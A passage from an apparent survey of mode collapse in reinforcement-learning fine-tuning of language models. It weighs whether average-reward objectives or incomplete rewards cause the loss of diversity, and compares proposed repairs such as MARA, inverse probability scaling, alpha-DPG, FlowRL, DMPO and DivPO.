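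The objective matters when something else forces a choice between problems. In the example with algebra and geometry, the model's single mix of methods forces that choice, and average reward favours the seven problems over the three. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the limited number of updates may also force a choice. Their weights roughly follow the slope of pass@16, so they changed how much progress on each problem counts towards the objective without changing any answer's score. The comparison in their table is therefore the closest this work comes to a test of the objective, although the weighting also changed which problems filled each batch.

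The objective has no direct influence on how the model handles problems outside the training set. If one method solves every training problem, keeping a second doesn't raise the average reward, even if only the second works on a problem the model is given later. The route-finding network described earlier shows this, since it lost accuracy on new pairs of points even though its reward was exact.

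## Is the objective at fault, or is the reward incomplete?

Much of the case against the objective depends on the claim by Korbak and colleagues that people would not want a language model to write only one text, even if that text were the best. Several commenters disagreed when Korbak restated this claim in a 2022 blog post. They argued that if variety matters, a reward that ignores it is incomplete, and that always giving the best answer is only a fault if variety does matter.

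### The exchange under the post

One commenter agreed with much of the post but thought that developers should often aim for a policy with zero entropy, in which the model always gives the output that looks best given its beliefs. The commenter made an exception for developers who sample a model several times and combine the results, since random variation helps if the attempts can't take account of one another. Even then, on this view, the right reward would be for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts had failed. A near-copy of a failed attempt would earn little under that reward, so the model would not settle on one answer.

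The same commenter regarded the KL penalty as a shortcut. A developer who wants ten different samples has no particular reason to ask for samples that resemble ordinary web text. The developer should eventually put diversity into the reward, though this is difficult in the short run.

Robert Kirk, who later led the Reddit summary study described above, made a similar objection. He distinguished collapse onto a bad output, which nobody wants, from collapse onto the best one, and said the post had not explained why the second is bad. He didn't think it was bad, at least for someone who studies language models as forerunners of systems that will act in the world. If diversity matters, he wrote, "you should just have that in your objective/algorithm".

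Korbak conceded part of this, agreeing that a policy that chooses actions should arguably pick the single best one in each situation. He thought the disagreement came down to whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a probability distribution over texts. A decision-maker has at most a practical reason to stay close to the original distribution. But closeness may be valuable in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense, because the original text records what people know and how they reason.

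Korbak also suggested that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward blindly. This is a good reason to use the KL penalty, but because it assumes the reward may have errors, it can't support the claim that collapse would be a fault even if the reward were perfect.

Kirk also partly agrees with Korbak and colleagues. The first commenter wanted diversity in the reward, but Kirk asked for it in the objective or the algorithm, and Korbak and colleagues also conclude that the objective has to change. Kirk disagrees with them more about how often diversity is valuable than about where to add it.

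Another reader compared finding the shortest route through a maze with forecasting the weather. Someone who wants the shortest route is better off with that route than with a random choice among several short ones, while a forecaster who can't work out what tomorrow will bring should give a distribution. On this view, a model needs varied outputs only because it doesn't know which output is best. But the comparison supports variety less than it seems to, because a good forecaster expresses the uncertainty in a single answer, such as a 70% chance of rain, just as the unsure assistant described earlier does best to reply "probably" every time.

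### When a narrow policy is safer

Designers sometimes want a model to collapse onto one answer. For example, they want it to refuse every time a user asks for instructions to make a poison. If it gives the dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average, a user who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Testing is also easier when a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, because one sample shows what every user will get. If its answers vary, a tester needs about 3,000 samples without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that one appears less than once in a thousand attempts. In a later discussion of mode collapse, one participant described the loss of entropy as plainly intentional.

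Another commenter under Korbak's post argued that staying close to the original model is safer. Human feedback on hard tasks, such as getting a model to tell the truth, may never be good enough to optimise without limit, and a model that stays near existing text has less room to exploit errors in that feedback. But this argument, like Korbak's Bayesian one, relies on the feedback being wrong.

Even without any scoring error, variety can protect against mistakes that nobody can yet detect. Suppose two software libraries do the same job, and each has an independent 10% chance of a hidden security flaw. An assistant that always recommends the first library has a 10% chance of exposing every user. If it recommends each library to half of its users, the chance of exposing everyone falls to 1%, with an 18% chance of exposing half. The expected share of exposed users is 10% in both cases, so a reward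 for each recommendation, based on the best available evidence, gives the two policies the same average. Designers who fear a failure everywhere at once would still prefer the split, because their concern is with all the recommendations together.

### Two suggestions on one screen

Suppose 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and an assistant shows each user two suggestions without knowing which they want. A reward that scores each suggestion by the share of users who want it correctly gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The policy with the highest average reward shows A twice, which gives 60% of users something they want. If the reward instead scores the pair by the share of users who want at least one of the two suggestions, showing A and B together scores 1.

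There is also an intermediate case, in which the developer rewards the pair but the model draws the two suggestions independently. If it suggests A with probability p each time, the share of users served is

$$0.6\,[1-(1-p)^2] + 0.4\,(1-p^2) = 0.4 + 1.2p - p^2$$

This is highest at p = 0.6, where it equals 76%.

| What the reward covers | How the model chooses | Best policy | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
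| Each suggestion alone | Either way | A both times | 60% |
| The pair | Each suggestion independently | A 60% of the time | 76% |
| The pair | Both together | A and B | 100% |

The best probability of A equals the share of users who want it only because there are two suggestions. With ten independent suggestions, the best probability would be about 51%.

The last row supports the critics, because when the model chooses the pair as a whole, its best choice involves no randomness. The middle row supports Korbak, because a model that can't coordinate its suggestions does best with a mixture, and always suggesting A is clearly worse. Which of them is right depends on whether the model can choose each output in light of the others. It can within a single reply that lists several options, but usually not across separate conversations, and the lighthouse stories came from separate requests.

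A comment under Conjecture's 2022 post on mode collapse argues that the reward model in RLHF misses some of people's preferences. It scores a prompt and one completion, so it can't account for preferences that depend on what else the model produces. People have such preferences because many copies of a deployed model are in use at once. The comment argues that this makes it extremely hard for training to reach a reasonable randomised strategy, perhaps requiring orders of magnitude more human judgements. It calls the problem fixable and suggests that OpenAI prioritise it according to how often customers care.

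The pair example also shows how much the choice between "reward" and "objective" depends on vocabulary. For any reward R given to a pair of independent samples, the quantity that training maximises is

$$J_2(\pi) = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,R(y,y')$$

If R is the average of two separate scores, the objective reduces to ordinary average reward. Otherwise, the same change to the training run can be described in two ways. A critic can call R the complete reward, of which the single scores were only a part. A defender of Korbak can point out that the formula multiplies probabilities together, so it is no longer linear in the policy and is a different objective.

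The way developers choose the KL penalty has the same gap. If raters see only one answer from each setting, they can't judge variety, so they favour the setting that gives the better answer. One commenter proposed showing raters three samples from each model for tasks such as generating story ideas. They could then prefer a more varied model without changing how they judge quality.

### A favourable bet

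Risk seems to be another case where maximising the average of a correct reward leads to bad results. Suppose a gambler can stake any share of their money in each round, with a 60% chance of winning an amount equal to the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The reward is money, measured exactly. Staking a share f multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, so a gambler who maximises expected money stakes everything in every round.

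After 20 rounds the mean is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times the starting amount. But the gambler has any money left only after winning all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, about 0.004%. Roughly one gambler in 27,000 ends with a million times the starting amount, and the rest have nothing. If the gambler stakes 20% each time, the typical result is 12 wins and 8 losses, which gives

$$1.2^{12} \times 0.8^{8} \approx 1.5$$

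times the starting amount.

Most people would say the first gambler has made a mistake, even though the money was counted correctly. The objective may seem to be at fault for averaging exact rewards, as in the case of variety.

Expected utility theory has a strong reply. Money is a correct measure of money, but it is not a correct measure of how much each outcome matters to the gambler. Someone who regards ruin as a disaster should give it a much lower score and then take the average as before. If the score is the logarithm of final wealth, the best stake maximises

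$$0.6\log(1+f) + 0.4\log(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. If the score is the square root of final wealth, the best stake is 5/13, or about 38%. The table gives wealth after 20 rounds as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Score for final wealth | Best stake | Median wealth | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 100% | 0 | 38 |
| Square root of money | 38% | 1.0 | 4.4 |
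| Logarithm of money | 20% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

All three scores rank the possible outcomes in the same order, since more money is always better. They differ in how much better they rate a larger sum than a smaller one, and that difference is enough to turn a reckless policy into a cautious one. In the bet, then, the reward is at fault, and the developer can keep average reward as the objective.

The reply implies that a perfectly specified reward, one that scores each output "exactly as the designers would", must also reflect how the designers would choose between gambles if it is going to be averaged. A grader can rank every story correctly without deciding whether a certain 5 out of 10 is exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. Reward models fitted to comparisons have the same gap. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer X to Y, and 90% prefer Y to Z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference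 in reward is about 2.2 for each pair, so average reward treats Y as exactly as good as an even chance of X or Z, even though no rater gave an opinion on that gamble.

### Where rescoring stops working

Expected utility theory rests on a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. People act as if maximising the average of some score for outcomes if their preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The preferences must rank every pair of gambles, contain no cycles, not jump abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and satisfy *independence*. Independence means that if someone likes two options equally, and each is mixed with a third option in the same proportions, they like the two mixtures equally.

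For a single prompt, a policy is a gamble over outputs, so the theorem applies to designers' preferences among policies. The gambler with the logarithmic score satisfies independence, but the researchers who wanted half of GPT-2's biographies to be about women violate it if each outcome is a single biography. They presumably liked good biographies of women and of men equally, so independence would require them to like any mixture of the two just as much. However, they preferred an even split to always writing about one sex.

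Changing the scores for the same outcomes makes the gambler cautious. The biographies need a different fix because, as the shortfall formula showed, no scores for single outputs can make a particular mixture of outputs the only best policy.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the real outcome is the whole collection of biographies. Preferences over collections may well satisfy the independence axiom, with a balanced collection scoring highest. This answer is legitimate and matches the critics' advice to include diversity in the reward, but it means giving up the assumption that outputs can be scored one at a time.

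Blaming an incomplete reward becomes less useful the more details the reward is allowed to include. A parent with one ticket and two equally deserving children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either child, which violates the independence axiom if the only outcomes are "the elder gets it" and "the younger gets it". The usual reply is that getting the ticket through a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. But if outcomes can include how they were chosen, expected utility can accommodate almost any preference, so it gives a developer little guidance on what to score.

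### What a single reward can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about a general version of this question for two decades. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal or purpose can be well understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues try to settle the matter in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) by working out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. These are the conditions of expected utility theory, plus one about how preferences extend over time.

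*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable goals, where neither of two outcomes is better and they aren't equally good either, and incommensurable goals, which have no common scale. A designer who thinks no amount of helpfulness could make up for a betrayal of trust can't convert both into one number without giving up that view. The paper also grants that "dogma" is too harsh a word for an idea that was meant to organise research and did so very productively.

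Other results concern *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind of specification includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

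A small example shows how such a task arises. A program has to spell two words, "colour" and "centre", and may use British or American spelling as long as it is consistent. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for spelling the first and second words the British way, and a₁ and a₂ the rewards for the American way. Both consistent policies should beat both inconsistent ones. But the totals for the consistent policies add up to

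$$(b_1+b_2)+(a_1+a_2) = (b_1+a_2)+(a_1+b_2)$$

which is also the sum of the totals for the inconsistent ones. If each consistent policy scored higher than each inconsistent one, the left side would have to be larger, so no such reward exists.

The difficulty disappears if the state records how the program spelled the first word, because the reward can then penalise a mismatch. A language model writing one document has this information, since it works from the text so far, but a model answering a thousand people separately has no record of what it told the others. The same limit causes the problem in the suggestions example, where the value of showing B depends on whether the user has already seen A.

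*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses another counterexample, in which two policies behave identically except in a state that neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can give one policy a higher value than the other, because the agent collects no reward in a state it never visits. A designer who cares how a model would behave in an emergency therefore can't express that concern as expected reward if the emergency never occurs.

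Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks in three classes. These are tasks with several separate objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks they call *modal*, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their result on risk is compatible with the expected utility reply, which handled the bet by scoring the gambler's final wealth after all 20 rounds, whereas a Markov reward scores each round as it happens.

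For the logarithm, a suitable reward for each round is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's wealth changed. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the total change. For the square root, the natural choice is the change in the square root of wealth. The reward for winning a given amount is then smaller if the gambler is already rich, so the state has to include current wealth. Results of this kind therefore always depend on how the state is described, and a more detailed description can sometimes remove the limit.

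Using several rewards at once can also overcome the limits of a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a chosen set of deterministic policies, even where one can't. Several rewards can also specify a mixture. Suppose one reward gives 1 to each biography of a woman and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to each biography of a man and 0 to the rest. If a developer requires both averages to be at least 0.5, only an even split meets the requirement. Each reward still scores one biography at a time, so the obstacle to specifying a mixture is the decision to combine all the scores into one average and maximise it, rather than the scores themselves.

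### Rewards that change with the policy

A developer can also keep one score per output but let the score change as the policy changes. The KL penalty does this if we count the penalty on each output as part of the reward, because an output's score then falls as the trained model becomes more likely to produce it. The reward then already includes diversity, as the critics wanted. Korbak and colleagues reply that this is no longer standard reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the policy being trained.

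The two suggestions show how such a score can keep a mixture stable. When the model suggests A with probability p, a slight increase in the probability of A scores 1.2(1 − p), and a slight increase in that of B scores 0.8p. If the model always suggests A, these scores are 0 and 0.8, so training pushes it towards B. At p = 0.6 both are 0.48 and the push stops. The mixture is stable only because the scores change with the policy. If the developer froze them at 0.48, every policy would earn the same average and nothing would keep the model at p = 0.6.

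Reinforcement learning with these broader objectives is called *general-utility* reinforcement learning. The objective can be any function of how often the policy produces each outcome, and average reward is the special case in which that function is linear. The problem is called *convex* reinforcement learning when the function's shape guarantees that every local optimum is also a global optimum. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty both meet this condition for a single prompt.

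### What the disagreement is still about

In this literature, a reward is usually assumed to be a score for one output. Under that definition, a perfectly specified reward can still lead to a policy that the designers reject, and the objective is at fault. If a reward may also depend on other outputs, on the history or on the policy itself, the same failure means that the reward was incomplete. The choice of definition doesn't change which policy is best or what a developer should do about the failure.

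Calling the reward incomplete can still mislead in practice, because it suggests collecting more human judgements or making them more accurate. Neither would help if the judgements are all about single outputs, since even perfect answers to "how good is this story?" don't show whether the next story should be different. A developer who accepts the critics' diagnosis needs judgements about sets of outputs, or a separate measure of how similar the outputs are. The first commenter seems to have had this in mind when describing the problem as difficult in the short run.

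The parties also disagree about whether training should preserve the reference model's proportions. Korbak suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences, so that training needs to adjust the model only slightly. GPT-2's biographies are a counterexample, because a model that matched GPT-2's proportions would write about women 7% of the time. The reference model is a convenient source of variety, but designers still have to decide which variety they want. Korbak and colleagues' own proposal, to define the target distribution first and then approximate it, would let designers choose different proportions.

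Finally, they disagree about how often variety matters. When a question has one correct answer, Korbak's claim that nobody would want only the best output is hard to believe, and the critics are right that a narrow policy is better. The claim is more plausible for stories and names. The first commenter thought few uses of language models involve several samples at once. That is probably true if we count only developers who draw several samples on purpose, but the number is much larger if we include people who use a model separately and whose essays, characters and business slogans reach the same readers.

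## Objectives that keep several good answers

The proposed repairs differ mainly in their target distribution. One makes all good answers equally likely, another makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, and several keep the reference model's proportions. Developers can reach these targets by changing the rewards, the divergence that training minimises, the number of answers scored together, or the examples and prompts.

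### Equal shares for every good answer

Under the KL penalty, two answers are equally likely when the rarer one earns just enough extra reward to offset its lower probability under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch of samples, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and gives every good answer y the reward

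$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

Answers A, B and C earn rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 and start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. With a reward threshold of 0.8 and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.90, while MARA raises B's reward to 0.951. The target distribution then gives A and B almost exactly half each and C 0.02%. At β = 0.001, the ordinary penalty would practically eliminate B, but MARA keeps A and B equally likely. A developer can therefore lower β to remove bad answers without losing good ones.

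The new reward cancels the reference model's influence among good answers, leaving only a constant reward and an entropy bonus. A bizarre text that scores above the threshold therefore gets the same target probability as an ordinary one. This is harmless if the reward is exact. But if a reward model supplies the scores, MARA stops the penalty from guarding against exactly the texts that the reward model overrates. Preference matching, which also relies on an entropy bonus, needed a special rule to keep the model from writing nonsense.

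The threshold also makes an answer's share drop abruptly just below it. At β = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.801 gets as large a share as the best one, while an equally common answer that scores 0.799 gets practically nothing.

When the task was to produce either 1 or 2, many MARA runs ended near an even split and were as accurate as runs with ordinary training. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user requests with a reward model. Chat answers have no natural reward threshold, so the researchers used an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table shows answer quality as scored by a second reward model, the number of distinct kinds of answer, and diversity of meaning.

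| Training | Quality | Distinct kinds | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Quality improved, but the evidence on diversity is weak. MARA did not restore diversity of meaning, and the largest gain over GRPO in the number of distinct kinds was less than two standard errors.

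### Shares in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. They call this *inverse probability scaling*. An outcome with probability p earns r/p in a share p of the samples, so its expected credit is r however common it is. The logits then follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

and stop moving when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward.

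Sinha and colleagues present the average of r/p, the reward for an answer divided by its probability under the policy, as a new objective. But this average equals the sum of all the rewards for any policy, so maximising it would do nothing. The method works because it treats p as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting update follows the gradient of the sum of rᵢ log pᵢ, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution. Changing only the rewards therefore also changes which divergence the method minimises.

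The algorithm estimates p from a group of samples. Suppose a group of 16 contains one correct answer 12 times, another correct answer 3 times and a wrong answer once. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for each copy of the first and 5.33 for each copy of the second, so each correct answer receives a total of 16. A limit on the scaling prevents very rare outcomes from causing huge updates.

The scaled version of GRPO visited both destinations about equally often throughout training on the grid where 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. It reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a grid with four equal peaks, but by only 29% with 16 peaks.

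The main test on language models was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles, each with a known list of valid solutions. A model may have to propose causal graphs that fit experimental results, three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, or logical rules that explain observations. The table shows the share of valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
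|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in diversity from any of the repairs, but they depend on the settings. For causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit, and the best one found 43.9%. The method found 17.6% with groups of four, barely more than GRPO, and between 26% and 35% with groups of 32.

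Both research groups also trained models to design drug molecules, with the standard algorithm REINVENT as the baseline. MARA increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4 to 12%, mostly within the variation between runs. Inverse probability scaling increased it from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on another. On the second task, REINVENT alone found 5,433 molecules in the MARA study but 1 in the other, so the set-ups must have differed and the gains are not comparable.

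### The trouble with proportional sampling

A policy that samples answers in proportion to their reward can give mostly poor answers if there are enough of them. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and 10,000 others have a reward of 0.01 each. The rewards add up to 101, so the policy gives the best answer less than 1% of the time, and its average reward is about 0.02 instead of the possible 1. Most questions have far more poor answers than good ones.

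The shares also depend on where the reward scale puts zero. For answers worth 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20, the proportional policy gives shares of 45, 45 and 10%. Adding 9 to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward, but it changes the proportional shares to 34, 34 and 32%. A developer therefore has to decide what a reward of zero means, which ordinary training never requires.

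Bandit theory adds a further objection. If the best reward is M, proportional sampling loses

$$M - \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

per round on average, for as long as it continues. With the original three rewards, the loss is 0.075 per round, or about 750 after 10,000 rounds. Alternating between A and B loses 50. A learner who explores only to find the best answer eventually stops paying this cost, but a policy with a proportional target never does. Regret does overstate the harm if the designers value variety, since it counts only the scores of single answers.

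When a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, proportional sampling has none of these drawbacks, because it never samples wrong answers and all correct answers earn the same reward. A threshold can bring graded rewards close to this case. If only answers above the threshold count as good, the permanent loss of reward from varying among them is at most the gap between the best reward and the threshold.

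MARA needs a small β as well as a threshold to achieve this. If the reference model gives all 10,001 answers equal probability, the target gives the best one 67% of the probability at β = 0.1 and almost all of it at β = 0.01. An exponential target can strongly favour the best answer without a threshold, but enough bad answers will outweigh any fixed exponent. ACTDE, whose final probabilities are also exponential in reward, left the wrong answer with a probability of 8% in the earlier example.

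A threshold helps only if the developer knows where to set it. A percentile cutoff removes that requirement, but it counts some answers in every batch as good, even when all of them are bad.

### Aiming at the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change how training approaches it. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with a parameter α, which runs from the forward KL at 0 to the reverse KL at 1. If p is the filtered model and π the trained one, a correct answer earns

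$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

up to a limit of 10, and a wrong answer earns −1. At α = 0.999, every correct answer earns almost exactly 0, which is the usual correct-or-incorrect reward minus a constant. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the trained model gives four times too rarely earns 1.83, and one that it gives four times too often earns −0.65.

The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, with 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems. At α = 0.25, the trained model had the highest pass@256 of any method tested, and its single-attempt accuracy was well above the untrained model's. It failed on only three of the test problems that the untrained model could solve in the same number of attempts. At α = 0.999, single-attempt accuracy matched GRPO's and coverage was usually somewhat better, but the model could no longer solve many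 hard problems. No model was best at every number of attempts. Models that used more varied proof steps and lemmas tended to do better with 256 attempts and worse with one.

Low values of α make training unstable without the limit on rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on one task with one model. They point out that a model trained this way follows the verifier less strictly. This does little harm in theorem proving, because Lean rejects the bad proofs, but it would matter more if the verifier checked whether the model obeyed a safety policy.

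### Flow methods and group targets

Generative flow networks are models trained to build objects, such as molecules, with probabilities proportional to a reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt the idea to language models. A small extra network estimates a normalising constant Z for each prompt, and training reduces the squared error

$$\left(\log Z + \log\pi(y) - b\,r(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^2$$

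FlowRL's error is zero for every answer when π(y) equals π_ref(y)e^{b r(y)}/Z. Training with the ordinary KL penalty already has this distribution as its target, with b = 1/β, although Zhu and colleagues describe FlowRL as a move from maximising reward to matching a distribution. They set b to 15, which corresponds to β of about 0.067 on their rescaled rewards. Like the KL penalty, FlowRL keeps answers with equal reward in the proportions they had under π_ref.

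Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the answer's length to stabilise training on long answers, but this also changes the target. When the new error is zero, a reward gap between two 1,000-token answers counts a thousand times as much as it did before. This makes little difference when answers are simply right or wrong, but with graded rewards the target would be extremely narrow.

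A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. A language model judge rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. However, PPO did better than FlowRL on two of the six benchmarks. GRPO may have been a weak baseline, since it left the model worse on one benchmark than before training.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead build a target from each group of sampled answers. Their method, DMPO, gives each answer a target share proportional to e^{r/T}, where T is a temperature. It computes the model's shares from the average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO objective. They motivate this as an approximation to the forward KL, which they don't use directly because its gradients can explode.

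The method works best with T near 1. Rewards in these experiments run from 0 to 1.1, so a perfect answer gets only about three times the target share of one with zero reward. The matching term therefore spreads probability over whatever the model sampled, and the preference for good answers has to come from GRPO. By itself, the matching term did only slightly better than GRPO. It also can't recover a solution that never appears in a group.

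Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They measured how close the model's solutions came to those of a conventional solver. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.1% after DMPO, compared with 38.4% after GRPO. These scores measure quality and provide little evidence of how many different solutions the model kept. The model's entropy was lower after DMPO than after GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity".

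### Scoring several answers together

Training on pass@k rewards a set of k attempts with 1 if at least one of them is correct, so an attempt affects the reward only when all the others fail. For the model that can solve seven problems in ten with algebra and the other three only with geometry, the best policy at k = 10 uses algebra 52% of the time. This policy solves nearly every problem within ten attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt is 51%, compared with 70% for always using algebra.

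Pass@k training does not reward a model for keeping a second method for a problem that one method always solves, but Kruszewski and colleagues found that it improved coverage on Lean proofs and left single-attempt accuracy largely unchanged. They also tested a version of GRPO that He, Fried and Welleck designed to favour unlikely proofs. It scored higher than α-DPG at α = 0.25 with one attempt but lower with four or more. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of two versions of pass@k training produced valid solutions most often, 62.7% of the time, but both versions scored lower than GRPO on solution quality.

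A developer can also reward difference directly, for example by subtracting a penalty when an answer resembles others in its group. Lanchantin and colleagues cite Cideron and colleagues (2024), who trained a music generator with a reward based on the similarity of embeddings. The developer has to decide how much weight to give difference relative to quality. Suppose two identical stories both score 9, while two quite different ones score 9 and 8.5 and have a similarity of 0.2. If the penalty is one point multiplied by the similarity, the different pair averages 8.55 and the identical pair averages 8. If the penalty is 0.2 points multiplied by the similarity, the identical pair has the higher average, at 8.8 compared with 8.71.

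### Choosing different training pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's objective but change the pairs of answers it learns from. Ordinary DPO contrasts the best answer in a pool with the worst. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), defines a group of good answers, whose rewards fall in a chosen top percentage of the reward range, and a group of bad ones near the bottom. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual good answer to the most typical bad one. They give no formula for the resulting policy.

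"Diverse Preference Optimization" (DivPO) asked models to describe random people and gave every correctly formatted answer the same reward. DivPO therefore paired valid answers with each other and trained the model to prefer the rarer one. Diversity was measured as the number of different names, cities and occupations per valid answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 24% before training. After training on fresh samples, it averaged 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO, and nearly all answers were still valid.

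In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With the cut-off at 30%, DivPO's words were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. The model then wrote whole stories from these words. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 50% increased the number of different words in a set of 16 stories from 709 to 921, but lowered the quality score from 0.164 to 0.153, below the untrained model's 0.161.

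Another option is to train for diversity before reinforcement learning begins. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model prepared this way kept more of its diversity during later training on mathematics and code.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, a repair that needs no training. The user asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Even a model that always gives its most typical reply can produce variety this way, because its most typical reply to such a request is a list of different jokes.

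Asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to list all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the valid ones under verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. Part of the gap came from where the instruction appeared. When the plain request was in the system prompt, as the verbalized sampling instruction was, it did slightly worse than verbalized sampling.

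Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* instead prompts the model to write a random string and then derive its choice from that string. Sakana AI reports that some reasoning models come close to true random sampling this way.

Both techniques leave the model unchanged, so they help only users or developers who know to use them. Neither would make the lighthouse stories that people get from an ordinary request more varied.

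### Which answers count as different

Inverse probability scaling requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same outcome. In HypoSpace, two descriptions of the same causal graph count as one outcome, but stories have no such rule. Sixteen lighthouse stories with slightly different wording would each have a frequency of one in sixteen, so the method would multiply all their rewards by the same number and nothing would change. A developer would first have to group the stories by plot or setting. Even on the grid with two destinations, the trained agent reached both but used only a few of the paths to each, because the method counted destinations rather than paths.

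MARA counts every distinct text as a separate answer. If one good idea has ten acceptable wordings and another has one, the first gets ten times the probability. Kruszewski and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original model's proportions, but then an idea that the model rarely produced remains rare.

DivPO lets the developer choose how to measure variety, and the choice affects the results. In the story-word task, Lanchantin and colleagues got 35.1% more distinct words than the untrained model when they selected answers by their probability under the model, 15.7% more when they selected by word frequency, and 2% more when they asked another language model to judge variety. Quality was also better than the untrained model's in all three cases. The first measure's advantage may not hold for other kinds of variety, because the evaluation counted distinct words.

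### Comparing the repairs

| Method | Needs a quality threshold | Quality | Diversity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Yes | Above GRPO | Mixed for chat | Chat models up to 3 billion parameters, molecules |
| Inverse probability scaling | No | More high-scoring molecules | 2.7 to 6.4 times GRPO's on puzzles | Grids, puzzles, molecules |
| α-DPG | No | Up to GRPO's level, depending on α | Best coverage at low α | One 7-billion-parameter proof model |
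| FlowRL | No | Disputed | Disputed | 7 and 32 billion parameters, mathematics and code |
| DMPO | No | Above GRPO | No direct measure | 7 billion parameters, optimisation and mathematics |
| DivPO | Yes, relative to the pool | Slightly below DPO on stories | Well above DPO | 8 billion parameters, personas and stories |

The rows don't form a ranking, because each study chose its own tasks and baselines. FlowRL has done poorly in other researchers' comparisons. Sinha and colleagues found it no better than GRPO on the grids and worse on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. Li and colleagues used the same six mathematics benchmarks as Zhu and colleagues, with a different 7-billion-parameter model, and FlowRL averaged 40.2% against 42.5% for GRPO. Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned FlowRL less carefully than their own, so their results are weaker evidence than a test by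 researchers with no method of their own to promote.

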